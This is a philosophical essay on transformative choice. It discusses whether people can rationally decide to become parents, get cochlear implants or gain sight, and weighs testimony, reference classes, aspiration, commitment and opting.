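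A woman deciding whether to become a parent needs some idea of how good and how bad parenthood could be, which she would have to get from parents. Sharadin claims too much when he says that she needs to predict only whether the experience will be good or bad. That would be enough if she were certain. But suppose she thinks it 70 percent likely to be good, and that a good outcome would be 2 points better than staying childless and a bad one 10 points worse. The expected gain from becoming a parent is then 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6, so she should stay childless even though she thinks the experience would probably be good.

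Harman thinks that other people's testimony can give someone enough evidence to decide rationally whether to become a parent. She imagines Cecile, who cannot picture loving anyone unconditionally and is puzzled when parents ask what she does with all her free time. Cecile's friends can still tell her what parenthood has added to their lives and what they have given up for it, and older friends without children can do the same for childlessness. A trusted adviser might tell her that the vast majority of people with her personality, in her situation, have richer lives as parents. Harman admits that Cecile may get a distorted picture, because people long kept quiet about postnatal depression and still say too little about how hard breastfeeding can be. But a decision based on incomplete evidence can still be rational if it fits the evidence the person has.

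Paul partly anticipated this reply. She wrote that nobody yet had the evidence to say which psychological traits make someone a contented parent, and that people who think they can judge this for themselves are fooling themselves. She suspected that more evidence would help only so far, because a person would still need to know facts about herself that only having a child could reveal. The first objection could become outdated as psychology advances. The second is harder to assess because it depends on whether the traits that matter can be detected before someone has a child.

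### Which parents' figures apply

Sarah Moss defends the view that people cannot know what a transformative experience will be like for them, and her argument relies on the possibility of hidden differences between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with childbirth. Suppose that 50 percent of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural, an injection for pain relief, do. A pregnant woman who has heard only the first figure might conclude that her own chance is 50 percent. If she is going to decline an epidural, she belongs to a different reference class, meaning the group whose statistics apply to her, and her chance is not 50 percent. If she is unsure which group she belongs to, she still does not know that her chance is 50 percent, even though the figure for all women is correct.

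The overall figure of 50 percent may be wrong for both groups. If a fifth of the women decline an epidural and their rate is 10 percent, the rate among the others must be 60 percent, because 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 50. A woman who thinks she is equally likely to accept or decline could average the two rates and get 35 percent. But she may belong to other groups, such as first-time mothers over 40, whose rates she has never seen, and any of those rates could change her estimate again.

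A prospective mother can find out what an epidural is and decide whether to have one, but the trait that separates delighted parents from miserable ones may be one that no researcher has measured, or that appears only after the birth.

Moss also holds that a probability can be a reason for a choice only if the chooser knows it. Suppose that parenthood is worth 10 to someone if it goes well and −5 if it goes badly, and that staying childless is worth 0. If she knows that it has a 50 percent chance of going well, its expected utility is 2.5, so she should have a child. If she knows only that the chance is somewhere between 10 and 60 percent, the expected utility could be anything from −3.5 to 4. Some versions of decision theory would then permit either choice, while stricter ones would permit neither.

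This supports Paul less than it seems to, because the same difficulty arises in choices that aren't transformative. A doctor may know that a drug cured 98 percent of the patients in a trial and made the other 2 percent much worse, but she can't rule out that her patient belongs to a group that does badly on it. If she can still reasonably prescribe the drug, it is hard to see why a well-informed couple can't reasonably choose to have a child. But Moss is right that people who quote the average for all parents need some reason to think they are typical.

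### What surveys of parents can settle

Paul considers what would happen if people ignored their own feelings and chose by statistics. She divides people into Lucky Parents, Unlucky Parents, Lucky Child-frees and Unlucky Child-frees. The lucky are better off than they would have been if they had chosen otherwise, and the unlucky are worse off. If most parents were lucky and most child-free people were unlucky, a person might decide to have a child on that basis alone.

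The studies Paul cites, all from 2013 or earlier, don't support that assumption. Parents seem to have higher highs and lower lows. On many measures, parents with children at home are less satisfied with their lives on average than people without children, while parents whose children have left home are about as satisfied as people who never had children. Robin Simon and Ranae Evenson found that no group of parents reported better emotional well-being than non-parents, whether grouped by income, marital status, gender, race, education or mental health. Psychologists' results were more mixed. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues found lower well-being among parents in 2004, but Katherine Nelson and colleagues found in 2013 that fathers were more satisfied with their lives than other men, though mothers were not more satisfied than other women. Paul calls the evidence mixed and controversial.

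None of these comparisons shows how many people are in Paul's four groups, because she defines the groups by what would have happened to the same person otherwise. An average difference of zero could mean that children don't affect anyone's happiness, or that they make half of parents much happier and the other half much less happy. A woman who knows only the average therefore cannot tell how much she is risking.

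People also choose whether to become parents, at least where they have contraception. Those who expect to enjoy parenthood are presumably more likely to choose it. If their expectations are reasonably accurate, the average parent is better suited to parenthood than the average childless person, and parents' reports will be too favourable a guide for someone with doubts. The childless group includes both people who never wanted children and people who wanted them but could not have them. Following the same people from before a first birth until some years afterwards would remove many of these differences, since researchers could compare each parent with her earlier self. But that comparison would not show how her life would have gone without a child.

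Paul also objects that choosing by the numbers seems bizarre. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but stays childless because the figures are against it. In a world where the figures favour having children, Anne has a child even though she has always thought it would make her miserable. Paul concludes that people must either ignore their own feelings or decide irrationally.

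The dilemma looks avoidable, because Sally can use her longing for a child to decide whose testimony is relevant to her. If people who longed for children tend to enjoy them more, she should use the figures for those people rather than for all parents. Anne should likewise look for people who shared her dread. Sharadin similarly argues that even if Sally imagines motherhood quite inaccurately, her delight in what she imagines reveals an attitude that will affect how she reacts to motherhood itself. Villiger has proposed that a person who combines testimony with reflection on her past and present desires can choose both rationally and authentically in Paul's sense.

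Harman explains why parents' answers about whether they regret having children need careful interpretation. A father who loves his daughter can reasonably be glad that she exists even if his life would have gone better without children. If he says he has no regrets, he may be expressing this gladness rather than comparing the two lives. People also tend to emphasize the merits of a choice they cannot undo. Both effects make contented answers more common, so a parent who admits regret despite love and social pressure may be giving better evidence than several who deny it.

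Regret is also different from unhappiness. Harman thinks everyday happiness is a poor measure of what parenthood offers, because an experience can be deeply meaningful and worth having even if it makes ordinary days less pleasant. She concludes that Cecile should ask what parents' judgements are based on, not that she should disregard them. A friend who talks about her work, her marriage and her evenings gives Cecile evidence about how the two lives compare. If the friend says only that she can't imagine life without Tom, Cecile learns mostly about Tom and little about how the two lives compare.

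## Gaining a sense, for oneself or for a child

Some people born without a sense can now acquire it. Surgeons remove cataracts from people who have been blind since birth, and they fit profoundly deaf people with cochlear implants, which let them perceive sound by electrically stimulating the auditory nerve. In a talk titled *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines a man, deaf from birth, who is considering an implant. He has built much of his life around the Deaf community, whose members share a sign language and a culture. He does not know what it is like to hear, so on Paul's account he cannot assign a value to hearing.

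The replies that worked for parenthood are much weaker here. A childless woman may have helped to raise a younger sister, but a man who has never heard anything has no similar experience to draw on. Nor can he imagine hearing by scaling up a familiar experience, as Kind thinks a babysitter can do for parenthood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both replies are most vulnerable when someone gains or loses a sense. Villiger adds that philosophers who think people can roughly imagine parenthood grant that it may be impossible to imagine seeing red for the first time.

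People can rehearse some of the skills a new sense requires. In *'Visual' parsing can be taught quickly without visual experience during critical periods*, adults blind from birth trained with a device that turns images into sound, and learned to tell overlapping shapes apart and to perceive a three-dimensional object as one thing. Such training might teach blind people how sight divides up a scene and how much work that takes, but not what colours look like. They would have to see to learn that, and they need testimony to get an idea of whether they would like seeing. The best testimony comes from people who gained sight late, because people who have always seen never had to learn how as adults.

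### What people see after late surgery

Researchers have studied two men, SB and MM, in unusual detail. SB lost his sight at 10 months and received a corneal graft fifty years later. MM lost his at three and had a stem-cell transplant in his right eye at 46. According to *Plasticity of the Dorsal "Spatial" Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals*, both could recognise colours and simple shapes fairly accurately but had great difficulty with faces, everyday objects and depth. The main problem seems to have been in the brain. Scans of MM showed very little activity in the areas that normally respond to faces and objects, and seven years after the operation he still could not use his sight efficiently.

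Larger groups show a similar pattern. *Learning to see after early and extended blindness* (May, Arach and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 42 studies of people who lost their sight in their first year and stayed blind for at least two years before treatment. Six months or more after treatment, they could usually judge colours, recognise simple flat shapes, tell faces from other things, and recognise a moving person's actions. They had trouble with contrast, with three-dimensional or partly hidden objects, and with using sight to guide their movements. They probably also had trouble telling one face from another.

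Their sight was also blurry. Among 149 people with usable records, acuity after treatment averaged about 20/230, so they had to stand 20 feet away to read letters that most people can read from 230. That is worse than the American threshold for legal blindness, 20/200, but better than the World Health Organization's, 20/400. People who had been blind for longer tended to see less well.

Surgery can still make a large difference. The American Academy of Ophthalmology summarises a study in which surgeons removed dense cataracts from 53 children over the age of eight. More than 90 percent improved from near blindness, and some approached normal vision. But participants in *Recalibrating vision-for-action requires years after sight restoration from congenital cataracts* took years to learn to guide their actions by sight after their sight was restored.

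### Whether they were glad

In the older case studies, SB became profoundly depressed, and several other patients grew more anxious after treatment. May and colleagues report that those who described these cases suspected that the patients had expected too much, and that what the patients saw contradicted basic beliefs they had formed about the world by touch. Some people given sight found it so hard to use that they went back to living as blind people. Two siblings reacted very differently. Latta, who reported their case, suspected that curiosity about the visual world and time spent earlier with sighted peers had helped the one who did well.

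Patients in a more recent study were much happier. Since 2005, Project Prakash has looked for children in India who were born with treatable blindness, and has paid for their surgery. By the time its surgeons had operated on about 400 children, its staff had screened more than 40,000, according to *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"*. In *Assessing the impact of a program for late surgical intervention*, Kalia, Gandhi and colleagues (2017) asked 58 patients who had been blind for 5 to 22 years how their lives had changed, and almost all reported improvements.

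Kalia and colleagues were surprised to find that quality of life did not correlate significantly with age at treatment or with how well people saw afterwards. Perhaps even slight vision helps a great deal, for example in crossing a road alone. But patients may also have answered generously because the programme had treated them for free, and they were judging their earlier lives from memory. A questionnaire given before surgery and again years later would be better evidence.

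The happier findings do not show that SB was merely unlucky, because nobody in the study had been blind for anything like fifty years. The study is therefore weak evidence about a middle-aged person who has organised a whole life around touch and hearing. The patients also had different alternatives from his. A blind child in a poor Indian village may have few chances of schooling or work, so even weak sight could improve her prospects considerably. But according to *Scholastic status of congenitally blind children following sight surgery*, regular schools turned away several Prakash children after their operations because the schools would not make allowances for weak eyesight and unfamiliarity with print.

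A blind teenager in similar circumstances therefore has good evidence that she would be glad she had surgery, much as Mary does about the mystery box. A fifty-year-old has evidence from only a handful of cases, some of them bleak.

### Cochlear implants and the people asked about them

With implants, it matters even more whose testimony it is. A woman who loses her hearing at forty remembers voices and music, so she knows roughly what she is trying to recover. She has usually spent her life among people who talk, and her brain learned to interpret speech in childhood. Adults born deaf generally find it much harder to understand speech through an implant, and many already have a language and a circle of friends that do not depend on sound. If Paul's deaf man hears that most adult recipients are satisfied, he should ask how many of them could hear earlier in life.

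He should also ask who was missing from the survey. Suppose 20 of 100 recipients stop using their implants and stop visiting the clinic, and 72 of the remaining 80 are satisfied. The clinic will find that 90 percent of its patients are satisfied, but if none of the 20 who left are, the figure for all recipients is 72 percent. Researchers should also ask about regret separately from use, since someone may wear the device every day for work and still wish he had never had the operation, and someone else may stop using it without regretting having tried it.

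People disagree about what counts as a good outcome for a child. Howard (2015) explains in *Transforming Others* that medical researchers often measure success mainly by how fluently a child speaks. Deaf advocates ask whether the child has full access to a language, whether spoken, signed or both. A child could do well on the first measure and badly on the second if her family and teachers kept her from signing while she was still struggling to follow speech.

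Early accounts of implants differed in this way. One recipient told Discover about recognising a bird's song, "and it was beautiful". Roslyn Rosen, then president of the National Association of the Deaf in the United States, criticised the government's 1990 decision to approve implants for children born deaf, telling the same magazine that most children with implants were still deaf children. Both can be true, because a child can enjoy birdsong and still be unable to follow a lesson. Mitchiner and Sass-Lehrer, in *My Child Can Have More Choices*, note that research on these decisions has focused almost entirely on hearing families. They studied Deaf mothers who had considered implants for their own children and who could judge from experience what a deaf childhood is like.

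### A worse state or a different one

These disputes reflect a disagreement about deafness itself. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes is the best-known defender of the view that disability is a "mere difference". She accepts that disabled people often have a hard time and that particular disabilities have drawbacks, but she denies that disability would make a person worse off overall without prejudice and a society designed for other bodies. Howard gives the example of Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where deafness was not a disability from the seventeenth century to the early twentieth.

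Elizabeth Harman thinks that deafness is worse than hearing. She accepts that deaf people have valuable experiences that hearing people miss, but says these "do not outweigh what is lost". Some losses, such as music and the sound of a car approaching from behind, would remain in any society. Howard replies that Harman needs to argue for the comparison, because listing what deaf people miss does not show that their lives go worse overall.

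Critics also object that if deafness were only a difference, it would be acceptable to deafen a hearing baby. Barnes answers that changing someone can be wrong even when neither state is worse, because the change itself causes hardship and interferes with another person's life. This seems right for adults, who would have to rebuild their friendships and their work. A baby has much less to rebuild, so Barnes's answer has to rest mostly on the wrongness of interfering, and this reason would also count to some extent against cochlear implants.

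Testimony does not settle the matter, because each side has a reason to discount the other's. Many Deaf people are glad to be deaf and say they would choose it. A critic can call this an adaptive preference, which the social theorist Jon Elster defined as a preference people form unconsciously because their options have shrunk. The critic can add that Deaf people have never heard music and so cannot know what they are missing. But hearing people have never lived in a signing community, and their preference for hearing may also come from attachment to the only life they know.

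Even people who have experienced both deafness and hearing are not neutral judges. Someone who goes deaf at sixty without gaining a sign language or Deaf friends can describe the loss of hearing better than she can describe Deaf life. An adult who receives an implant after being deaf from birth knows Deaf life well but does not hear as hearing people do. Both can correct particular mistakes, such as the belief that deaf people live in constant frustration or that an implant restores normal hearing, but they cannot easily say which whole life is better.

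### Choosing for a baby

About nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, so most people who decide about implants for babies know little about deafness. *Avoiding Assumptions* (DesGeorges, 2016) describes the parents of Lizzy, a seven-month-old just identified as deaf. They go to a workshop on the choices ahead and find a room full of deaf and hard-of-hearing people signing to one another. The mother's first, private feeling is grief. She would be wrong to treat that feeling as evidence about Lizzy's future, because she has only just met people who could tell her what such a future is like.

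Lizzy is too young to decide, and her parents cannot simply wait until she is old enough. Implants are generally thought to work best before the age of three, while a child's brain is still learning language. If her parents wait until she is sixteen, she will get to choose, but an implant will probably help her much less, and she will choose with the values of someone who grew up deaf.

Parents often justify decisions like this by predicting that the child will be grateful, much as people justify their own choices by thinking "I'll be glad I did it." Howard argues that such a prediction is never enough. She retells a story about an old circus clown from the Fratellini family, who said on French television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. His father could have foreseen this gratitude, but that would not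 have justified breaking a child's legs.

Howard proposes that parents predict the child's attitude under each choice, then ask whether that attitude would be reasonable or might only be a way of coping with fewer options. The clown's gratitude fails this test because his father broke his legs to limit him to a single career. With unbroken legs, the son would also have been glad, and there would have been no reason to doubt his gladness, so the father should not have broken his legs.

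Howard then applies the test to Stevie, a deaf baby in an example of Harman's. Stevie will probably grow up glad of his mother's choice, whether she accepts or refuses the implant. For example, as a deaf adult he might value his own life at 60 and life with an implant at 50, while with an implant he might reverse those scores. Howard concludes that Stevie's future attitudes cannot decide the matter, so his mother has to look for other reasons. Howard does not infer that the options are equally good.

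The method works well for the clown but gives no answer for Stevie, and this difference partly depends on the dispute about deafness. Howard says that Stevie's mother can reasonably deny that refusing an implant would significantly reduce his options. Someone who agrees with Harman would say that it would, and could then suspect that deaf Stevie's gladness is adaptive while trusting the gladness of Stevie with an implant. The method would then favour surgery. So parents cannot use it to avoid deciding whether deafness takes away important options, though it does stop them from counting the child's approval in only one of the two futures.

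According to Bioethics Today's *The Impossibility of Regret*, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace sees no inconsistency in being glad of one's own disability while choosing that one's children should not have it. He thinks that deaf parents who refuse an implant for their child are confused. Wallace is right that a parent can love her own deaf life without wanting the same for her daughter, but it doesn't follow that every parent who refuses an implant has missed this. Howard describes a single deaf mother who signs at home, while medical experts advise raising children with implants using speech both at home and at school. She may refuse because she doubts she could provide that upbringing, or because she wants a language she can share fully with her son.

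### The comparison with non-identity

A puzzle about future people looks similar to Stevie's case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, the philosopher Derek Parfit described a common intuition that "what is bad must be bad for someone". Suppose a woman is taking a medicine that would give any child she conceived now a painful illness, though the child's life would still be worth living. If she waits two months, she will have a healthy child, but a different one, from a different egg and sperm. If she does not wait, most people think she chose badly, yet her child cannot complain of being worse off, because he would otherwise never have existed. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Harming Future Persons*, philosophers first raised this non-identity problem in the late 1970s, and Parfit made it famous in 1984.

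Stevie will exist whether or not he has the operation, so if an implant would make his life better, refusing it would make him worse off. But his view of which life is better will depend on what his parents choose. This differs from Parfit's problem, where the choice makes nobody worse off, even though outsiders can easily tell that the healthy child's life is better. His parents' choice may well make Stevie worse off, but the two adults he could become would disagree about which of them is worse off.

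Paul's account of the self brings the two cases closer together. In *Whose Preferences?* (2020), she treats a person as a series of connected selves. She holds that gaining sight after lifelong blindness, or getting a cochlear implant, replaces one kind of self with another, and that no higher-order preference reconciles the two. If that is right, deaf Stevie and implanted Stevie are different adult selves, and each owes his existence to the decision. Nilanjan Das and Paul wrote a chapter on transformative choice and non-identity in a Routledge collection on Parfit.

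The comparison is limited, because Paul still says that one person persists through the change. The baby who would undergo the surgery is the same person as the adult who will live with the result, and he already has interests, in avoiding pain and in learning a language, that do not depend on what kind of adult he becomes. An unconceived child has no such interests. Stevie's parents can therefore give him reasons for their decision that would make sense to him whichever adult he becomes, such as ensuring that he is never without a language he can use fluently.

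The comparison helps explain why gratitude is weak evidence that a decision was good. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can be delighted with the money and still think the decision was terrible. Similarly, an adult can be glad to be who he is without endorsing the choice that made him that way.

### A right to discover who one will become

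Most of the debate about transformative choice concerns people choosing for themselves or parents choosing for young children. Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, asks when someone may try to stop another adult from making a transformative choice. He counts rational persuasion as interference, along with coercion and manipulation. For example, the deaf man's hearing sister might press him to have the implant, and his Deaf friends might press him to refuse it.

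Akhlaghi rejects three answers to the question of when people may interfere: when the experience would be bad for the chooser, when interfering is in the chooser's best interests, and when the choice would not maximise the chooser's expected utility. He argues that all three require knowledge nobody has beforehand. The last two also leave it unclear whether the interests of the present person or the future one should count. He still thinks interference is sometimes permissible, for example to stop someone who wants to go on a killing spree to find out what it is like.

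He proposes instead that people have a moral right to decide for themselves whether to discover, by making a transformative choice, how their lives will go and who they will become. He bases this right on the value of self-making. Someone who makes such a choice does not control who she will become, but she decides to find out, and this makes her partly the author of her own life. Other people therefore have a duty not to interfere unless something outweighs the right. The duty is stronger when the choice is more likely to change her core values, so it takes much more to justify stopping someone from going to university than from trying her first cheeseburger. A friend can violate the right even with a good argument, by offering it too early or too forcefully, or by pretending to know what the experience would be like for her.

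Duarte d′Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, agree that people interfere in such choices too readily, but they reject the right. They argue that it covers some choices it should not and leaves out some it should cover, and that applying Akhlaghi's account takes as much foresight as applying the ones he rejects. The last objection is persuasive. Akhlaghi thinks we may stop a friend from cutting off the lower half of his body, because protecting the friend from pointless harm outweighs the friend's right to discover what it would be like. That judgement relies on a forecast of how the experience would turn out for the friend. If forecasts are allowed in extreme cases, it is hard to see why well-supported ones should count for nothing in milder cases.

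The right also offers little guidance on declining a transformation. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, argues that people also have a right not to undergo transformative experiences, because by refusing they can affirm the choices they have already made. He bases this right on self-authorship too. For an adult, the two rights are compatible. The deaf man may have the implant or refuse it, and his relatives should tell him what they know and let him decide.

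Akhlaghi leaves open what happens when one person chooses for another, and his argument is hard to extend to that case. A baby cannot decide to discover anything, and she has no earlier choices to affirm. If her parents choose surgery because they are curious about who she will become, she bears the risk of their discovery. Paul's suggestion that people choose for the sake of revelation has the same limit, since a parent cannot appeal to a wish the child has never had.

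Parents therefore have to rely on the child's interests, which Akhlaghi says nobody can know well enough in advance to justify interfering with an adult. They cannot avoid the decision, since refusing surgery also shapes the child. If they can decide responsibly, predictions about another person's transformed life must sometimes be good enough to act on, and Akhlaghi's case against the three answers is much weaker. An adult's right to choose would then rest mainly on the fact that it is her life, which is a good reason even when others can predict her future quite well.

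The value of self-making can still guide parents after they decide about the implant. If they choose it, they can teach their child to sign, introduce her to both Deaf and hearing adults, and let her decide when she is older whether to keep wearing the device. If they refuse it, they can tell her honestly what it might have done and what it could still do. Her later decisions will reflect her upbringing, as everyone's do, but she will know more about the life her parents didn't choose for her than they knew when they decided.

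## Learning to appreciate wine without yet seeing its value

Unlike parents choosing for a baby, an adult choosing for herself can appeal to her own wish to find out who she would become. Suppose a woman who enjoys wine well enough at dinner is thinking of taking a year of evening classes in it. Her friends talk about certain bottles with delight, and she would like to appreciate wine as they do. She can't yet say what is good about it, which is largely why she would need the classes.

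She can get part of an answer from the methods that worked for durian. She could ask former students whether they were glad they enrolled, and if nine in ten were, she would have a reason to enroll too. But she wants the classes to change her taste, and she wants to see the value of wine for herself, not just be pleased with the outcome. Several philosophers think such a choice can rest on something other than the expected value of its result.

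### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes choosing on the basis of revelation, the discovery of what an experience is like. A person can know in advance whether she wants that discovery, so she can assign it a value. McQueen (2017), in *Choosing to be changed*, quotes Paul as saying that someone who chooses the experience on this basis must prefer to discover whether and how her preferences will change, while someone who declines must prefer not to discover this. The woman would then enrol to learn what wine is like for a person who understands it, even if she would no longer enjoy the cheap bottles she likes now. She could still use the standard method, with the value of discovery in place of the value she doesn't know.

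McQueen distinguishes a strong and a weak version of this proposal. In the strong version, revelation is the only rational basis for a transformative choice. In the weak version, which McQueen attributes to Paul, revelation is the only rational basis for someone who wants to choose based on what her future would be like, and she may have other reasons too.

Even on the weak version, it is unclear what kind of value revelation has. If it is the value of how the discovery will feel, the woman cannot know it in advance, and Paul's original problem returns. If it is the value of knowledge, she can assess it more easily, but it seems irrelevant to many decisions. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, thinks it odd to treat having a child as a choice about whether to have an experience, and odder still to treat it as a choice about whether to know what something is like. She objects that Paul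 has replaced the problem with a related one that was never difficult, rather than solving it.

Suppose the woman values the discovery at 3 and the loss of her evenings at −2. The total favours enrolling, but it leaves out whether she will like what she discovers, and Paul's argument started from the claim that this matters too much to leave out. Leaving it out does little harm with wine, because a year of disappointing classes is a minor loss, but whether someone will like what they discover as a parent could be most of what is at stake in deciding to have a child.

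Revelation also gives the woman no way to rank two unknown futures, since learning the violin instead would reveal something too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Agnes Callard objects that if people value revelation for its own sake, they have no way to value one revelation more than another. Paul could reply that people are more curious about some things than others. They are, but the woman would probably have a reason for her curiosity, such as having once been moved by a violinist. She would then be relying on a partial idea of what is good about the violin, rather than choosing to discover something whatever it turns out to be like.

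The remaining objection is that choosing for the sake of revelation ignores other people. A man who asks his wife why she married him will not be satisfied to hear that she wanted to find out what it would be like. McQueen reports that the philosopher Shupe raised this objection about parents who choose cochlear implants for their children, but thought it did not apply to having a child or changing career, because those choices mainly affect the chooser. McQueen disagrees, because they also affect partners, relatives and the future child, who can reasonably expect the chooser to have thought about them.

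Paul might answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests, that this objection is moral and would apply equally to someone who married purely out of self-interest. Paul would then be defending the claim that choosing for revelation is rational, but also conceding that curiosity should often be a small part of the decision. Wine classes suit Paul's proposal unusually well because they hardly affect anybody else.

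McQueen suggests that people can rely on their practical identity, meaning the values, roles and commitments they endorse. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She cannot know what it would be like or how it would change her. But she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and this gives her a reason to go no matter how the experience feels. She may later come to value other things, but McQueen replies that this need not trouble a person who wants her decision to reflect who she is now.

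Julia can reason this way because she is already a doctor. The woman considering the classes wants to acquire a love of wine, a value she doesn't yet have, so she cannot cite it as her reason for taking them.

### Acting on a provisional reason

In a 2018 book, Callard says people in this position are engaged in aspiration, or working towards a value they do not yet fully understand. Aspirants act on what she calls proleptic reasons, which are provisional reasons directed at a good of which they have only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp".

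In the first few weeks the woman might take notes on each glass mainly because the teacher tells her to, and because she trusts that her friends are enjoying something real. She assumes that a good wine is smooth and fruity. In the tenth week she compares two bottles and finds that the sharper one still interests her when the glass is nearly empty, so she drops that assumption. She now has a better reason to continue than she had to start, and she can see what was wrong with her original reason. Callard holds that it was rational for the woman to start even though she could not have properly said what she was aiming at.

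Aspiration, unlike revelation, has a specific goal. Someone who chooses for revelation gets what she wanted whatever she discovers, but an aspirant fails if she never comes to appreciate wine. An aspirant can also compare two futures if she has some idea of what is good about each. On Callard's account, her choice is authentic too, because she deliberately works at becoming a certain kind of person.

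The account assumes that the learner's later judgement is better than her earlier one. But a class that merely rewarded students for praising expensive bottles would also change her taste and lead her to see her old preferences as crude. She needs a check that does not depend on the teacher's approval, such as whether she can pick out the wines she claims to prefer when the labels are covered. Such checks are harder to find for someone who aspires to a religious faith or a political cause.

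Aspiration also takes time. The woman learning to appreciate wine can be disappointed, revise her idea of good wine, or stop, all before wine has become important in her life. A patient who must decide tonight whether to have an operation does not have that time. She may aspire afterwards to make something of her new life, but she could not have gradually learned to see its value before choosing it.

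Callard thinks parenthood is a less sudden break than it seems. People often spend a long time thinking about whether to have children and learning what they can, so the decision is "embedded in a longer transformative journey". This is partly right, but unlike the wine student, who prepares by drinking wine, the prospective parent prepares by reading, talking and perhaps looking after other people's children. She does most of her learning after the birth, when she can no longer back out as a student can by dropping a class.

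### Committing when the reasons run out

An aspirant may still have two good options and no decisive reason to prefer either. Suppose the wine class meets on the same evening as a choir the woman would like to join. Each is better in some ways, and neither seems better overall. Chang tests whether such options are equally good by slightly improving one of them. If the class and the choir were equally good, adding a free bottle at the end of term would make the class better than the choir. If the bottle doesn't make the class better, they were not equally good. Chang describes such options as *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

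Chang argues that a person in this situation can create a reason by committing herself. The woman might put her will behind some feature of the class, such as the close attention that tasting requires. Her commitment gives her a new reason to take the class, and she may now have most reason to take it. On this view, the choice changes her, if only slightly, before she has tasted anything. Most writers on transformative choice focus on later changes, which come from an experience or event that the choice leads to.

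Chang holds that commitment can create reasons, but not that people can justify anything by committing to it. The reasons a person has independently of her will take priority, and a commitment can settle the matter only when those reasons do not. If having a child would make someone suicidal, she cannot make it the right choice by committing to it. Chang also distinguishes committing from going along with one's friends and from picking an option arbitrarily, neither of which creates a reason.

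The view remains controversial, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, because many philosophers deny that the will can create reasons. It is also hard to apply when the future is unknown. Someone who doesn't know which of two options is better may feel just as undecided as someone whose options really are on a par, and she may commit herself to the worse one.

Chang would reply that people can usually assign at least a rough value to an unfamiliar life, partly from its objective goods, such as a close family bond. She notes that we can know having a child will be better than being skinned alive. That is true, but someone deciding whether to have a child needs to compare it with not having one. Commitment seems most defensible when the person has gathered the evidence they can get and it still favours neither option.

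### Opting, converting and drifting

Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that decision theory applies to such choices at all. Her essay *Opting* (1984/85) compares the theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She calls a very large personal decision *opting* when it has four features. It is likely to change the person's core beliefs and values, it is irreversible or prohibitively hard to reverse, and the person knows both of these things when deciding. The rejected option also stays with them as a kind of shadow, and they may judge their life partly by comparison with it. One of her examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved.

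A person who is *converting* also knows that her life is about to change, but she feels compelled and does not believe she has a real choice. Afterwards, she typically regards her old life as wrong. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy was converting when he went to live as a peasant. A person who is *drifting* knows she is making decisions but does not notice that any of them is big. She can see only later that a series of small steps settled the course of her life. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who wrote in 1977 that people can become locked into a career or marriage without ever definitely deciding on it.

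Someone who opts is like the commuter who would grow fond of rain, except that her core beliefs will change as well as her preferences. Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of the essay, includes a note about a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring like his friends who were parents. He had a child, became boring, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit asks how anyone could assess whether he chose correctly, who would be answering, and on whose behalf.

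Ullmann-Margalit does not conclude that people who opt are irrational. "Rational" can mean optimal, reasonable, or merely not mad, and a person who cannot find the optimal choice may still manage a reasonable one. The 1984/85 essay leaves open whether this is possible in general, but it recommends breaking a big decision into small, reversible steps. For example, a couple can live together before they marry, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post there. By 2006, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she was advising people who face big decisions to try to act reasonably rather than optimally.

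The wine student can easily follow this advice by going to a single tasting before she pays for a year. A prospective parent has no comparable first step. Ullmann-Margalit would presumably agree, since she says the strategy is not always available.

This strategy has a risk, because people also drift by taking small steps. After three years, the wine student may have a full cellar and a circle of friends who talk about little else. She could still give wine up, but it would be much harder than after one tasting. To act reasonably, she has to ask before each step both whether it is small and how hard it would be to go back. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that people often avoid such questions because they find opting so hard to face. They pretend that a big decision is an ordinary one, or dwell on one option until it seems inevitable.

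### Gut feeling and authenticity

Some of the people Ullmann-Margalit consulted told her that trying to be rational about a life-changing decision was a mistake, and that one should go by instinct. Another note in *Big Decisions* gives the example of Phoebe Ellsworth, who was considering a job at another university. Halfway through a balance sheet of pluses and minuses, she said, "Oh, hell, it's not coming out right!" and decided to look for more pluses on the other side.

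In *Deciding to be authentic*, Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) investigated why people favour intuition in some decisions. In their first experiment, 654 American adults each read about one of twelve kinds of decision, including choosing a partner, a kitten, an investment and a medical treatment. Those who read the romance version imagined meeting Alex and Taylor at a café and feeling strongly that Alex was the better match. They then imagined spending an afternoon with a relationship counsellor, listing and weighting the qualities they wanted, and arriving at scores of 35 percent for Alex and 65 percent for Taylor. In the story, more time would change neither the feeling nor the scores. Because the analysis was already complete, participants could not prefer intuition just to save effort.

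Participants thought they relied on intuition more than they should and deliberated less than they should. On a seven-point scale, they agreed at an average of 4.69 that they used intuition for such decisions and 4.25 that one ought to. For deliberation, the averages were 4.69 and 5.03. On a five-point scale where 5 meant definitely choosing the intuitive option, they averaged 3.37 for what they would do and 3.06 for what they should do. They recommended intuition more for romance than for investing.

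In the second experiment, 555 people read about Sarah, who followed either her gut or her analysis in one of the same twelve decisions. They judged her choice more authentic, and a better reflection of her true self, when she followed her gut. The difference was large for romance and small for investing and medical treatment. The difference in authenticity tended to be larger for decisions where people in the first experiment had more strongly recommended intuition over deliberation, with a correlation of 0.82. People also judged Sarah more committed when she followed her gut, but the size of that effect did not correlate with the recommendations.

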